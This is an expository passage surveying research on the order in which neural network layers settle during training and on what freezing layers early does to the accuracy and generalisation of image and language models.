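Raghu and colleagues applied SVCCA to two networks trained on CIFAR-10: a small network with four convolutional layers, and a ResNet with thirty blocks in three groups. They compared every layer at each checkpoint with every layer of the finished network. In both networks, layers closer to the input reached their final form earlier, "with the exception of the very top layers". This observation led them to propose freezing layers from the bottom up.

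The exception may arise because the labels largely determine what the top layer must output, which would leave it less freedom than the middle layers. Raghu and colleagues compared two convolutional networks that started from different random weights and found that the lowest and highest layers were similar across the two networks, while the middle layers were less so.

Some patterns in these comparisons come from the measure or the architecture rather than from learning. A batch normalisation layer scores almost the same as the layer before it because SVCCA ignores changes of scale. In the ResNet, shortcuts carry each block's input forward, which makes blocks resemble the ones below them. Thirty blocks settling in order are therefore weaker evidence than thirty independent measurements would be.

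Agrawal and colleagues measured relative weight change in a ResNet-18, a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, and AlexNet, an older and shallower network with five convolutions. They trained each for 150 epochs from five random starts. Apart from the two CIFAR collections and MNIST, they used Fashion-MNIST. The size of the weight change varied with depth as follows:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST |
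|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | rises, then levels off in the last stage | rises all the way up | rises, then falls in the last stage |
| VGG-19 | lowest in lower layers, highest in middle | low in lower layers, higher in middle and upper | highest in middle, lowest in upper layers |
| AlexNet | highest in middle layers | rises all the way up | rises all the way up |

The lower layers changed less than the middle ones in every case, while the upper layers showed no consistent pattern. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a deep network doesn't need the full capacity of its upper layers for an easy task, so training changes those layers little. AlexNet is shallower and may need all its layers even for MNIST. This explanation fits the reset tests, in which the upper layers of a VGG network on CIFAR-10 were robust to resetting and had moved less on average.

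If that is right, a lower layer may change little because it has already learned what it needs, while an upper layer may change little because it never had much to learn. Relative weight change doesn't distinguish these cases. The experiments also kept the learning rate constant, whereas most training runs reduce it, so the weights were more likely than usual to keep changing late in training. The results show that lower layers change less than middle ones, but not that lower layers settle first.

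Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, offer some indirect evidence from a small vision transformer they trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet. They measured how strongly different parts of an image were related in each layer's activations. These relationships changed only modestly in the lowest layer, which turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and most in the last block. Kapil and Upla did not compare each layer with its own final state, so their results don't show which layer settled first.

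### Language models

The early evidence on text came from recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a memory of earlier ones. Raghu and colleagues trained a multi-layer recurrent network on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and found that its lower layers settled faster. Morcos and colleagues also found that recurrent networks settled from the bottom up.

For transformers, the most direct evidence comes from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They ran the last batch of training text through each model at a series of checkpoints, from the untrained model to the final step (143,000). They used linear CKA to compare the activations at each checkpoint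 with those at the final one.

They scored what each attention part and each feed-forward part (MLP) adds to the residual stream, rather than the stream itself. Neighbouring layers share most of the stream, so scoring it would make them look alike even if they added different things.

Lower layers settled sooner at every model size, and larger models settled sooner overall. After 20% of training, the 2.8-billion-weight model had an average CKA of 0.8 for its feed-forward parts and 0.7 for attention, while the two smallest models were at about 0.5. The difference arose mainly because more of the upper layers settled early in the larger models. In the smaller models, layers reached their final state only towards the end of training.

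Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe nearly all layers of the larger models as stabilising within the first 20% of training, but a CKA score of 0.8 still leaves room for change. For a single neuron, that score would mean its outputs have a correlation of 0.89 with its final outputs, and the remaining difference may include things the model needs. Elsewhere, they count a layer as settling early if its CKA reaches just 0.45 within the first 10% of training.

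They used that lower threshold to look for properties associated with early settling. Attention layers whose weights made fuller use of the available dimensions tended to settle early, with correlations of 0.73 to 1.00 across the five models. For the feed-forward parts, the correlation was 0.63 in the smallest model and no more than 0.36 in the others. The researchers stress that they have not shown that either causes the other.

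Some of the same models look much less settled under a stricter measure. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) describe each layer by a dictionary of example activations. As they go through a large body of text, they try to rebuild each new activation from a few already in the dictionary. If the error is too large, they add the new activation, labelled with the text and token that produced it. To compare two checkpoints, they divide the number of labels that appear in both dictionaries by the number that appear in either. Two dictionaries of 100 entries each, with 80 in common, would score 80/120, or 0.67.

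Leask and colleagues built such dictionaries every 10,000 training steps for three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Only the first two layers settled before the end, reaching a score of 1 in the last third of training. At the second-to-last checkpoint, the similarity was lower in each successive layer.

The layers settle in the same order as in the CKA result, but far later. Part of the gap comes from the choice of models, because CKA also showed slow settling in the smaller Pythias, and the dictionary study left out the two largest. The dictionary measure is also more sensitive to small changes. An activation is either added or left out depending on an error threshold, so a slight change can reverse the outcome, and each entry affects which activations are added later. A layer's dictionary entries could therefore keep changing even if the layer itself changes little.

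Some evidence still supports the dictionary measure. Leask and colleagues tested it by matching layers between separately trained copies of GPT-2 in two sizes. It found the right layer 88% of the time for one size and 89% for the other, compared with 69% and 61% for CKA and 50% and 44% for SVCCA.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Pythia measurement on models much larger than 2.8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The nearest evidence comes from OLMo 2, another family with public checkpoints. *StructLens* (2026) follows the 7-billion-weight version through six checkpoints from its main training and one from the next stage. For each layer, it links the tokens of a text into a tree and measures how often neighbouring tokens form a connected group. The results were similar at all checkpoints in the lower layers, while in the middle layers the late checkpoints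 differed from the earlier ones, which fits a bottom-up order. But the tree captures only one aspect of a layer's activations, and others could have changed in the lower layers without altering it.

Weight changes in a model of similar size look less orderly. *LayerCheck* (2026) plots the size of the updates in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 transformer layers, and describes a wave-like pattern that varies across layers and training steps. It aims to save storage by not copying every layer at every checkpoint. Like the results for image networks, these plots show where the weights are changing but not whether the layers' outputs are close to their final form.

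The training schedule may account for some apparent settling. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compares checkpoints of the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 with the untrained model. The representations followed a general trend over the long main stage of training but were inconsistent from one checkpoint to the next. Later in training, the developers lower the learning rate steadily to zero to stabilise the model. As the rate approaches zero, the weights of every layer stop moving, whether or not the layer has anything left to learn. A late rise in a layer's similarity to the final checkpoint could therefore be due to the schedule as much as to the layer itself.

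### What a high score leaves open

Different models can have similar activations even before training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models from different families on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 between two trained models and 0.864 between versions of the models with random weights. Untrained transformers apparently have similar activations because of how they are built, and training makes them less similar.

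The effect isn't universal. Kornblith and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 had lower layers similar to those of networks trained on CIFAR-100, and that both were much less similar to untrained networks. Usama and Chang also didn't compare a model with its own starting state, which is the comparison a settling curve needs. Still, their result shows that 0.8 isn't impressive in itself, so a reader needs to know where the curve began.

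Suppose one layer's score starts at 0.7 and another's at 0.1, and both reach 0.8 after a fifth of training. A plot of raw scores shows them level at that point, although the first has covered a third of the distance to 1 and the second more than three-quarters. Diehl Martinez and colleagues also measured the untrained model, so readers can check where each layer started.

Layers within one network can also resemble each other early in training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports high CKA between many pairs of layers at early checkpoints of a language model, and lower similarity later as the layers took on distinct roles. In the vision transformer that Kapil and Upla trained, the average similarity between layers, measured by both CKA and SVCCA, fell sharply in the first epochs and then levelled off. A fairly high early score may therefore reflect what all the layers have in common, such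 as traces of the input, more than what one layer has learned.

CKA can also go wrong in the other direction. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) used it to compare the input and output of each layer in RoBERTa, a language model that reads a whole text at once. The researchers recorded activations only at the first token, a special marker that is the same for every text. The first layer's input at that position is therefore identical for every text, and subtracting the average, as CKA does, leaves only zeros. The score was near zero, which made the first layer look exceptionally important. Yet when only some layers were trained on new tasks, including or excluding the first layer changed the average result by less than 0.2 percentage points. In a study of settling, the same mistake could make a layer appear never to settle.

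Usama and Chang cite earlier work that found further faults in CKA. A transformation can change the CKA score without changing the network's behaviour, the score can be close to its maximum when there are too few inputs for the number of neurons, and similarities among the inputs can inflate it.

Two models can behave differently even when an accurate score shows that their activations are similar. Usama and Chang found that average CKA was higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906). Two checkpoints of one model may behave more alike than these separate models did. But a small difference in activations can still change an answer, so a layer with a CKA of 0.95 may have something important left to learn.

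## Why lower layers tend to settle first, and how firm the order is

In most networks that researchers have followed through training, the lower layers' activations come close to their final form before the upper layers' do. *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?* (Chen, Yuille and Zhou, 2023) calls this layer convergence bias and explains it by the shape of the loss around each layer's final weights. Lower layers may also stop early because they no longer receive a useful gradient, and part of the order may come from how researchers measure it. The cause matters for freezing because a layer that has finished learning is safe to freeze, but one that has stopped only for lack of a useful gradient may have a lot left to learn.

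### Flat minima and steady gradients

If we plot the loss against one weight and hold the others fixed, the curve near its minimum looks like a valley. The flatter the valley, the more slowly the gradient changes as the weight moves, and the better the gradient at one step predicts the next few. In a sharp valley, even a small movement can reverse the gradient. Chen and colleagues report that lower layers have flatter minima than upper ones. They conclude that the lower layers' gradients are therefore more stable and predictive, which lets those layers train faster.

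The argument is less simple than it sounds, because a flat valley also has small gradients. If the curvature is h, the gradient is h times the distance from the minimum, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies that distance by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1, this gives:

| Curvature h | Each step multiplies the distance by | Steps until 1% of the distance is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 90 |
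| 5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 18 | −0.8 | 21 |
| 21 | −1.1 | never |

A minus sign means the weight overshoots and lands on the other side of the valley. The layer with curvature 5 learns faster than the sharper layers and much faster than the flatter one. So flatness can explain why lower layers learn fast only if the upper layers are sharp enough to overshoot, or if something else, such as noise from small batches, makes gradients in sharp layers unreliable.

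Overshooting is realistic. Lee (2026) points out in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* that steps are stable only while the largest curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 in the table. Lee also cites earlier work in which gradient descent on the full training set drove the curvature up to that limit.

But sharper curvature can also help. In *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates*, Zeng, Bhatt and Ganesh (2026) gave the final layer a higher learning rate than the layers below, which kept it close to optimal for the features those layers produced. This made the loss curve much more sharply for the layers below, especially early in training. Zeng and colleagues argue that the resulting stronger gradients help those layers learn faster. Their result is compatible with Chen's if learning is fastest at a moderate curvature, as in the table, but in that case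 flatter isn't always faster.

Flatness also depends on the scale of the weights. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) uses a model with one weight in each of two layers and the loss (1 − w₁w₂)². The loss is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 1. The curvature is 2w₂² for the lower weight and 2w₁² for the upper weight. At w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, the lower layer has a curvature of 8 and the upper layer 0.5. At w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5, the curvatures swap, although the two models compute the same thing. A layer can therefore be flat just because the weights in other layers are small.

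The choice of optimiser should also affect the order in which layers settle. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024) reports that curvature varies greatly between the parts of a transformer, and that plain gradient descent performs poorly because it applies one learning rate to all of them. If lower layers settled first only because a shared learning rate suited them better, Adam should weaken the pattern. Yet the same order appears in the Pythia language models, and developers normally train language models with Adam or a variant of it. A cleaner test would train the same network once with each optimiser and compare when its layers settle.

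### Coarse patterns and fine detail

Chen and colleagues also found that lower layers tend to learn the low-frequency parts of a task, where the output changes slowly as the input changes. Upper layers usually learn the high-frequency parts, where the output changes over short distances. Neural networks usually fit the low-frequency parts first, so this finding would fit the order in which layers settle.

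A result in *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis* (Dandi and Jacot, 2021) points the other way. They studied extremely wide networks, where each layer makes a separate contribution to reducing the error, and split the error into components of increasing frequency, or degree. For a network with two layers of weights, they proved that the lower layer contributes about i² times as much as the upper layer to learning the component of degree i. The two layers therefore contribute about equally at degree 1, but the lower layer contributes about 25 times as much at degree 5.

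The reason is that the lower layer's gradient passes back through the activation function, which multiplies it by that function's derivative. Differentiation amplifies rapid variation. For example, the derivative of sin(kx) is k·cos(kx), whose amplitude is k times as large. Dandi and Jacot also report that experiments on deep networks support the theory.

The theorem concerns the ratio between the two layers' contributions to learning, and the lower layer's relative contribution grows as the frequency rises. This doesn't imply that lower layers mostly learn fine detail, since both layers can still learn low frequencies faster than high ones. Even so, the theorem is hard to reconcile with lower layers finishing first. Most of the error that remains late in training has high frequency, so the lower layer should contribute a larger share of the learning then than it did at the start.

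The two results disagree about which layers favour high frequencies, but they come from different settings. In Dandi and Jacot's theory, each layer's contribution at a given frequency is fixed from the start and the features barely change, so there is hardly any settling to explain. In an ordinary network, those contributions can change. Chen's frequency result might result from the order of settling. If the lower layers stop changing while the network is still learning coarse patterns, the upper layers have to learn the fine detail because only they are still changing.

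Dandi and Jacot illustrate their theorem with the edge detectors in the lower layers of convolutional networks, but in doing so they conflate two kinds of frequency. An edge is a rapid change from one pixel to the next within an image, whereas the theorem is about how rapidly the network's output changes as the whole image changes. A simple edge filter is a weighted sum of pixels, so in the theorem's terms it has degree 1, which is a low frequency.

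A third study, Xu and Zhou's (2020) *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster*, measures how rapidly the correct answer changes as the activations entering each hidden layer change. The mapping from those activations to the correct answer is the function that the layer and everything above it still have to learn, and the more rapidly the answer changes, the higher the function's frequency. Xu and Zhou trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 500 units on MNIST. Before training, the frequency was higher for the upper layers than for the lower ones. By the end of training, the order had reversed, and the frequency fell from each layer to the next. They saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 when they compared versions of ResNet-18 with different numbers of convolutional sections.

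This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues. Suppose the points along a line belong alternately to classes A, B, A and B. The class changes three times, so the function has a fairly high frequency. If a lower layer folds the line so that points of the same class land together, the layers above need only one boundary. They then complete a high-frequency task by learning a low-frequency function of their own inputs. This suggests that upper layers settle later because their task becomes easy only after the lower layers have learned useful features.

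*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) develops a theory of how features build up from layer to layer, but it analyzes layers trained one after another. This setup fixes the order in advance, so the theory can't explain why lower layers settle first when all layers train together.

### Finished layers and missing gradients

Researchers used to expect lower layers to learn more slowly, because the error signal can shrink on its way down. If each layer halves it, ten layers reduce it to about a thousandth. *Layer-Specific Adaptive Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (2015) tried to speed up the lower layers for this reason. On CIFAR-10, its adjusted version of gradient descent was 1.3 points more accurate after 5,000 steps but no better after 60,000.

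Zeng and colleagues present Chen's finding as a challenge to this view. But a layer can also appear to settle early because it receives almost no gradient. Such a layer stays close to its random starting state, so its similarity to its final state would score high throughout training, even though it had learned almost nothing.

A layer could also learn something useful and then stop receiving a strong enough gradient too soon, since gradients throughout the network tend to shrink as the loss falls. Adilova and colleagues report that some researchers think lower layers settle early because the loss is smoother for them, while others think it is because their gradients vanish. Some also say that lower layers stay closer to their starting weights than upper layers do. Adilova and colleagues point out that some of these explanations contradict each other, and that it is unclear whether lower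 layers stop changing because they have reached their best state or because gradients can no longer reach them.

Staying close to their starting weights can't explain in general why lower layers settle first, because in Zhang and colleagues' VGG network the upper layers moved less on average. In networks where resetting the lower layers ruins the predictions, those layers must have received enough signal to learn something, though they might have been able to learn more.

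Modern training methods make gradient size a poorer explanation. Adam divides the average of a weight's recent gradients by their typical size, so a small but consistent gradient can still produce a normal step. Normalising a layer's output also puts the gradient at right angles to the layer's weights, so each step makes the weights larger overall and later steps change them proportionally less. This slows down layers with very large gradients.

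Forward-Forward training gives each layer its own objective instead of passing an error down from the output. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) measured when each layer reached a target accuracy, and the upper layers still got there later. With 1,000 units per layer instead of 100, the lower layers reached the target sooner and the upper layers later. A gradient that shrinks on its way down can't explain why the lower layers finished first, because no gradient travels between layers. But the upper layers still had to learn from inputs that kept changing until the layers below had settled.

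In ordinary training, one could test whether a lower layer has stopped too soon by taking a checkpoint at which it appears to have settled, freezing the other layers, and training it alone with a higher learning rate. If the loss fell substantially, the layer had stopped too soon. In the deep networks described earlier, the upper layers took tiny steps, but the loss stopped improving when they were held fixed, so a layer that changes slowly hasn't necessarily finished training.

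### Upper layers inherit changes from below

The usual measurements favour the lower layers from the start. Write aₖ(t) for the activations of layer k at checkpoint t, and θₖ(t) for its weights:

aₖ(t) = fₖ(aₖ₋₁(t), θₖ(t))

If an upper layer had its final weights from the first step, its activations would still differ from their final values while the lower layers were changing, because its inputs would differ. SVCCA and CKA compare activations, so they would show the layer settling late even though its weights were already final. Leask and colleagues found that similarity declined steadily from layer to layer near the end of training in Pythia, as we would expect if small changes accumulated from lower layers to upper ones.

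A layer doesn't have to settle after the one below it, because it can ignore the part of its input that is still changing. Raghu and colleagues found an exception to the usual order at the very top of the network.

To separate inherited changes from slow learning, researchers could give a layer its final inputs but its earlier weights, and compare the result with its final activations:

fₖ(aₖ₋₁(T), θₖ(t)) compared with aₖ(T)

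Any difference must then come from the layer's own weights. Zhang and colleagues' checkpoint swaps do something similar, but they measure the network's error instead of the similarity of activations. In their small MNIST network, only the first layer failed the reset test, so by this measure the upper layers were ready before it, the reverse of the usual order. The test shows only that the finished network didn't need the changes to the upper layers' weights, not that those weights had stopped changing.

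Another approach is to restart training with the lower layers already at their final weights and the upper layers at the same random starting weights as in the original run, so that only the inputs to the upper layers differ. If the upper layers then learn quickly, they settled late in the original run because their inputs kept changing. If they still take a long time, they learn more slowly even with stable inputs.

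Higher layers also influence how lower ones learn, because each layer's gradient depends on the layers above it. Lee measured how strongly layers affect each other's learning in small five-layer networks, 512 trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and 512 with a noisy form of gradient descent. The networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks fit their training examples early but keep reorganising internally long afterwards.

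At various points in training, Lee copied a network and pushed one layer of the copy over 32 steps. In the AdamW networks, the pushes together moved the layer's weights by about a tenth of their size. The copy and the original then trained on under the same conditions, so any later difference came from the push. Lee tracked each layer's stable rank, which is roughly the number of patterns that share the layer's weight:

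r = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The σ's are the strengths of the patterns, strongest first. Three equally strong patterns give a stable rank of 3, while strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give 11/9, or about 1.2.

Early in training, pushing one layer had little effect on the others, and the effect did not vary consistently with distance. Late in training, the effect was stronger and, on average, largest in neighbouring layers, smaller in layers two away and smallest in layers three away. This pattern held in almost every AdamW network and in more than nine-tenths of the others. Lee links the change to neighbouring layers lining up, so that the strongest output patterns of one become the strongest input patterns of the next.

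The experiment leaves out the first layer, so it can't show whether that layer settles first. But it shows that a layer can look settled by one measure while still changing in another way. In the AdamW networks, the average stable rank of the upper four layers fell from at most 256 at the start to about 6 or 7 by step 4,000. It stayed in that range until training ended at step 150,000, while the layers' influence on each other continued to develop.

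### Dividing the fall in loss among the layers

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, avoid comparing activations by asking how much each weight's own movement changed the loss. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, uses the fact that a small step changes the loss by approximately the sum, over all the weights, of gradient times movement:

L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ · Δθᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for weight i, and Δθᵢ is the change in that weight. Each term is one weight's allocation. If a weight has a gradient of 2 and moves by −0.1, its allocation is −0.2, which lowers the loss. If another has a gradient of −1 and moves by −0.05, its allocation is +0.05, which raises the loss. Together they lower the loss by 0.15. Adding up the allocations of all the weights in a layer, over all the steps, gives the layer's total contribution.

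Training uses small batches, but the allocation uses the gradient over the whole training set, which makes the method slow. The approximation is also inaccurate when the gradient changes during a step. Lan and colleagues therefore combined the gradients at the beginning, middle and end of the step with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, and divided the step further if necessary. They kept the accumulated error below 1% of the change in loss.

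A layer whose weights don't move gets an allocation of zero, even if changes in the layers below alter its activations. This removes one source of bias from the comparison between lower and upper layers. The allocation still depends on the other layers because they affect the gradient, and it measures how much a layer has helped reduce the loss rather than how close it is to its final state.

The team trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In a typical step, only slightly more than half of the weights helped. The average ranged from 50% to 58%, depending on the network and optimiser. The same weights didn't help every time. In a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a weight reversed direction on average about once every 6.7 steps. Learning came from a small surplus of helpful movements over harmful ones.

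Some whole layers did more harm than good. Over ten runs of the ResNet with ordinary gradient descent and momentum, the first and last layers consistently raised the loss, while all the others lowered it. The team then froze each of the two harmful layers at its random starting weights, in separate experiments:

| Layer frozen from the start | Effect on the other layers | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
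| First | helped less, especially its neighbours | no better, but cheaper to train |
| Last | helped less, especially its neighbours | lower training and test loss |

A positive allocation doesn't mean that training a layer is useless. The first layer's movement raised the loss when counted alone, but apparently let other layers lower it by more. Gavrikov and colleagues always found the first convolution critical in fully trained ResNet-50s, yet this smaller ResNet did just as well when its first layer never trained, because the other layers could adapt to the untrained layer.

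Reducing the last layer's learning rate to a tenth had much the same effect as freezing it. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer was reacting too late to changes in the others. With the usual momentum of 0.9, each step relies on information that is nine steps old on average. When they lowered momentum for the last layer alone, its allocation improved almost in proportion to the reduction in delay, and the layer went from hurting training to helping it a great deal. But the neighbouring layers then began to hurt training. The layers were partly competing for the same improvement, so a layer's total allocation doesn't show how much worse the network would do if that layer weren't trained.

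Not every network had harmful layers. Every layer helped in the plain MNIST networks. With Adam, the first layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet was still consistently harmful, but the last two were harmful only in some runs, and a plain convolutional network had no harmful layers.

Lan and colleagues also found that layers learned in bursts, often at exactly the same step. For each digit class in a three-layer MNIST network, they marked each layer's 20 highest peaks, which are steps where the layer contributed more than it did just before and after. Peaks in all three layers coincided an average of 9.4 times, compared with 0.4 when they randomly shifted each layer's record by up to two steps.

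Layers can make their best progress on the same steps even though lower layers settle first. They all respond to the same batch and the same loss at each step, but the lower layers' share of the progress declines over thousands of steps. The shared timing is evidence against a strict sequence in which one layer finishes before the next begins.

### What happens when two networks exchange averages

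If lower layers have flatter minima, they should tolerate larger changes to their weights. Adilova and colleagues tested this kind of tolerance by averaging the weights of two separately trained networks. They measured the barrier, which is the loss of the averaged network minus the average loss of the two originals. A barrier near zero means averaging did no harm.

Pairs of ResNet-18s were trained on CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation is known to affect averaging, so it was replaced with identity layers. The networks in each pair differed in the order of their training data, their starting weights or the part of the data they trained on. Averaging the whole networks produced a barrier in every case, but averaging any one layer while keeping the rest of one network unchanged did not.

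Next they averaged growing groups of layers, working up from the bottom or down from the top. The barrier came from the middle layers, and the network tolerated averaging at either end. A VGG network behaved similarly. These results don't fit the idea that the loss simply becomes sharper with height, because averaging the upper layers should then have caused the most trouble.

These results count against the idea that tolerance falls steadily from the bottom of the network to the top. They don't refute Chen and colleagues' account of flatness, because that account concerns the loss close to one network's final weights, while two networks can be far apart, by a distance that may differ from layer to layer. A group of layers can also cause a barrier because the layers no longer fit each other, even if each one has a flat minimum.

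How well the lower layers tolerated averaging also depended on how the networks were trained. With different starting weights and a low learning rate, the lower layers of the two ResNets could no longer be averaged without producing a barrier. In a 12-layer language model trained under the same conditions, some lower layers produced barriers even when the researchers averaged one layer at a time. When the last layer shared its weights with the first, averaging it produced a barrier as large as the whole network's. In pairs of smaller Pythia models, averaging the last layer produced a sizeable barrier even without shared weights.

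### Exceptions to the order

The evidence is strongest for the lowest layers. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tracked several properties of Pythia's activations during training and found that the earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase. This may be because they have the fairly simple task of turning tokens into a basic representation for the rest of the model to use. The middle layers changed the most, increasingly compressing the model's representation of the text. A layer can change a lot and still finish early, so this doesn't prove that the middle layers finished last, but it doesn't look like a steady progression from bottom to top.

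Predictable patterns of weight change can also move between layers in no obvious order. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) looked for such patterns in the rows of a transformer's weights. In a model with 70 million weights, the share of rows showing a pattern rose first in layer 5, where it peaked at 22.1% at step 28,000. Layer 3 led from step 32,000, and layer 4 had the highest peak, 42.1% at step 84,000. In a model with 410 million weights, the share rose in layers 18 to 21 together and peaked between steps 110,000 and 120,000.

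These results show that a layer can become active again after a quiet period. In the smaller model, freezing layer 4 at step 30,000 because little seemed to be happening there would have prevented the largest wave of predictable changes in the network. The results don't show that layer 5 reached its final form before layer 3, because a wave of predictable changes isn't the same as settling.

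## What freezing does to what the network learns

A layer that looks settled may still be changing in small ways that matter. Researchers can test this by freezing the layer partway through training and measuring how well the finished network performs. Raghu and colleagues did this with a method they call Freeze Training. In a network with L layers, layer i trains for the first i/L of the run and then stays fixed. If a ten-layer network trains for 100 epochs, the lowest layer stops after 10 epochs, the fifth stops after 50, and the top layer trains to the end. In their ResNet they froze whole blocks by the same rule, so the lowest of the thirty blocks trained for a thirtieth of the run.

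They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with this ResNet and a small convolutional network, averaging ten runs. Freezing saved computation, and both networks also generalised better than with ordinary training. The paper shows this gain only as curves, without numbers, so its size is hard to judge. They write in the abstract that the method makes networks overfit less, but in the conclusion only that it can "potentially even increase generalization performance".

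The experiment also doesn't show whether freezing would help a network that already had good protection against overfitting. Both ordinary networks contained batch normalisation, and Raghu and colleagues shifted the training images at random, which makes them harder to memorise. But they don't mention weight decay or dropout (switching off random units during training), or any attempt to tune such methods for the comparison.

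Later tests on image networks were less encouraging. MosaicML's *Layer Freezing*, part of the documentation for a training library, describes a similar schedule. The schedule sped up training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet by about 5% but lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. The accuracy of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 rose from 75.82% to 76.22%, but MosaicML did not repeat the run and advises caution. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* uses a more elaborate method, which lowered accuracy by 0.15 points for a ResNet-32 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 and by 0.66 points for a ResNet-50.

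### Why freezing might help

A network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples. A frozen layer can't learn any more of these details, so the network has fewer weights left to memorise them with. Raghu and colleagues compare this to early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out examples stops improving. Early stopping ends training for the whole network at once, whereas freezing ends it for each layer at a separate time.

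Freezing layers doesn't always reduce capacity by much, though. Most of VGG's weights are in its first fully connected layer, so freezing every convolution below it would leave plenty of capacity for memorisation.

Freezing might also help for a reason unrelated to overfitting. It reduces how much the weights move in total, much as a lower learning rate does, which helps if the learning rate was too high. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues, 2026) examines a milder version of freezing, in which groups of layers learn more slowly than the rest. The researchers trained a range of image networks from scratch, using 38 ways of grouping and slowing the layers.

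In the ten-epoch runs, changes in test accuracy closely tracked changes in training loss, with a correlation of −0.996. This suggests that the main effect of slowing some layers was not to prevent overfitting, which should have improved test accuracy by more than the training loss could explain. The learning rate also mattered. At a rate of 0.01, slowing all the layers equally lowered accuracy in all six architectures, by 2.9 points on average. At 0.1, it raised accuracy in four of the six, with an average gain of 1.8 points across all six.

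These results come from short runs, in which networks are still far from fitting their training images. After 100 epochs, the training loss had nearly levelled off, and the remaining differences followed the gap between training and test accuracy instead. This would be consistent with an effect on overfitting, but the evidence comes from only three networks.

Groups with a learning rate of a hundredth of the normal one or less were close to frozen. After one epoch, they did about 1.2 points worse than expected from their lower average rate alone.

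### Layers that have adapted to each other

Freezing the lower layers forces the upper ones to work with whatever the lower ones have already learned. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) found in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that this can hurt performance even when the lower layers are fully trained.

They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on about 645,000 photographs from 500 ImageNet classes, and it reached 62.5% accuracy. They then froze its first n layers, reset all the layers above to new random weights, and retrained those upper layers on the same photographs. This tested whether training could find a good solution again. One existed, because the original upper layers had worked well with these same lower layers.

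With one or two frozen layers, the new network did as well as the original. With three to six it did worse, most of all with four or five and only slightly with six. With seven, there was little left to relearn. When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers train along with the new ones, the drop in performance disappeared at every depth.

They call the cause "fragile co-adaptation". When two neighbouring layers train together, each adjusts to the other. One unit might come to respond to both wheels and faces because a unit above it has learned to tell them apart using other signals. The pair works well, but if the upper unit has to start again while the lower one is frozen, it may not relearn an arrangement that depended on both changing. The lowest two layers probably avoid this problem because edges and patches of colour are useful to many different upper layers.

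Yosinski and colleagues also froze layers taken from a network that had learned the other 500 classes. Accuracy then fell both because co-adaptation between layers was broken and because the features were partly specialised for the wrong classes. Broken co-adaptation caused most of the loss when they froze three to five layers, and specialisation caused most of it when they froze six or seven. Each network took nine and a half days to train on one graphics processor, so they did only a few runs at each depth.

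This experiment is harsher than Freeze Training because it discards the upper layers. Freeze Training keeps the weights that the upper layers learned alongside the lower ones, so they don't have to be relearned. The warning applies most strongly when lower layers are frozen so early that the layers above have hardly begun to learn.

### Lower features that improve as upper layers train

Co-adaptation explains why upper layers may struggle with frozen lower ones. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that the lower layers themselves are unfinished, because they keep improving as the layers above them learn. They illustrate this with a network that has to learn the function

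x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

The first two terms are simple and account for much of the answer, while the last is complicated and has a small coefficient. Ideally, the lower layers would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ and leave the rest to the upper layers. But if the lower layers train alone, they try to fit the whole function as well as they can. Since x₃ also affects the answer, they may end up with something like

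(x₁² + 0.32x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴

The lower layers have mixed x₃ into a feature that should contain only x₁. Once the upper layers learn the complicated term, that term no longer contributes to the error. Including x₃ in the lower layers' feature then no longer reduces the error, and training moves the feature back towards x₁². Freezing the lower layers before this happens keeps the mistake in place, and every layer above has to build on it.

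#### The theorem

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for networks whose units square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. One network, the teacher, produces the correct answers. A second network, the student, has the same pattern of connections but more units, and learns from examples of the teacher's answers. Layer ℓ of the teacher can express polynomials of degree 2^ℓ, and the teacher's final answer is the sum of all the layers' contributions, each multiplied by a weight αₗ. The proof relies on an assumption they call the information gap, that each layer's weight is much smaller than the weight of the layer below, so most of the answer comes from the simpler features.

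Their main theorem is that the student can learn such a teacher to any desired accuracy, using data and computing time that grow only polynomially with the number of inputs and the required accuracy. Methods that learn the whole function in one step need vastly more.

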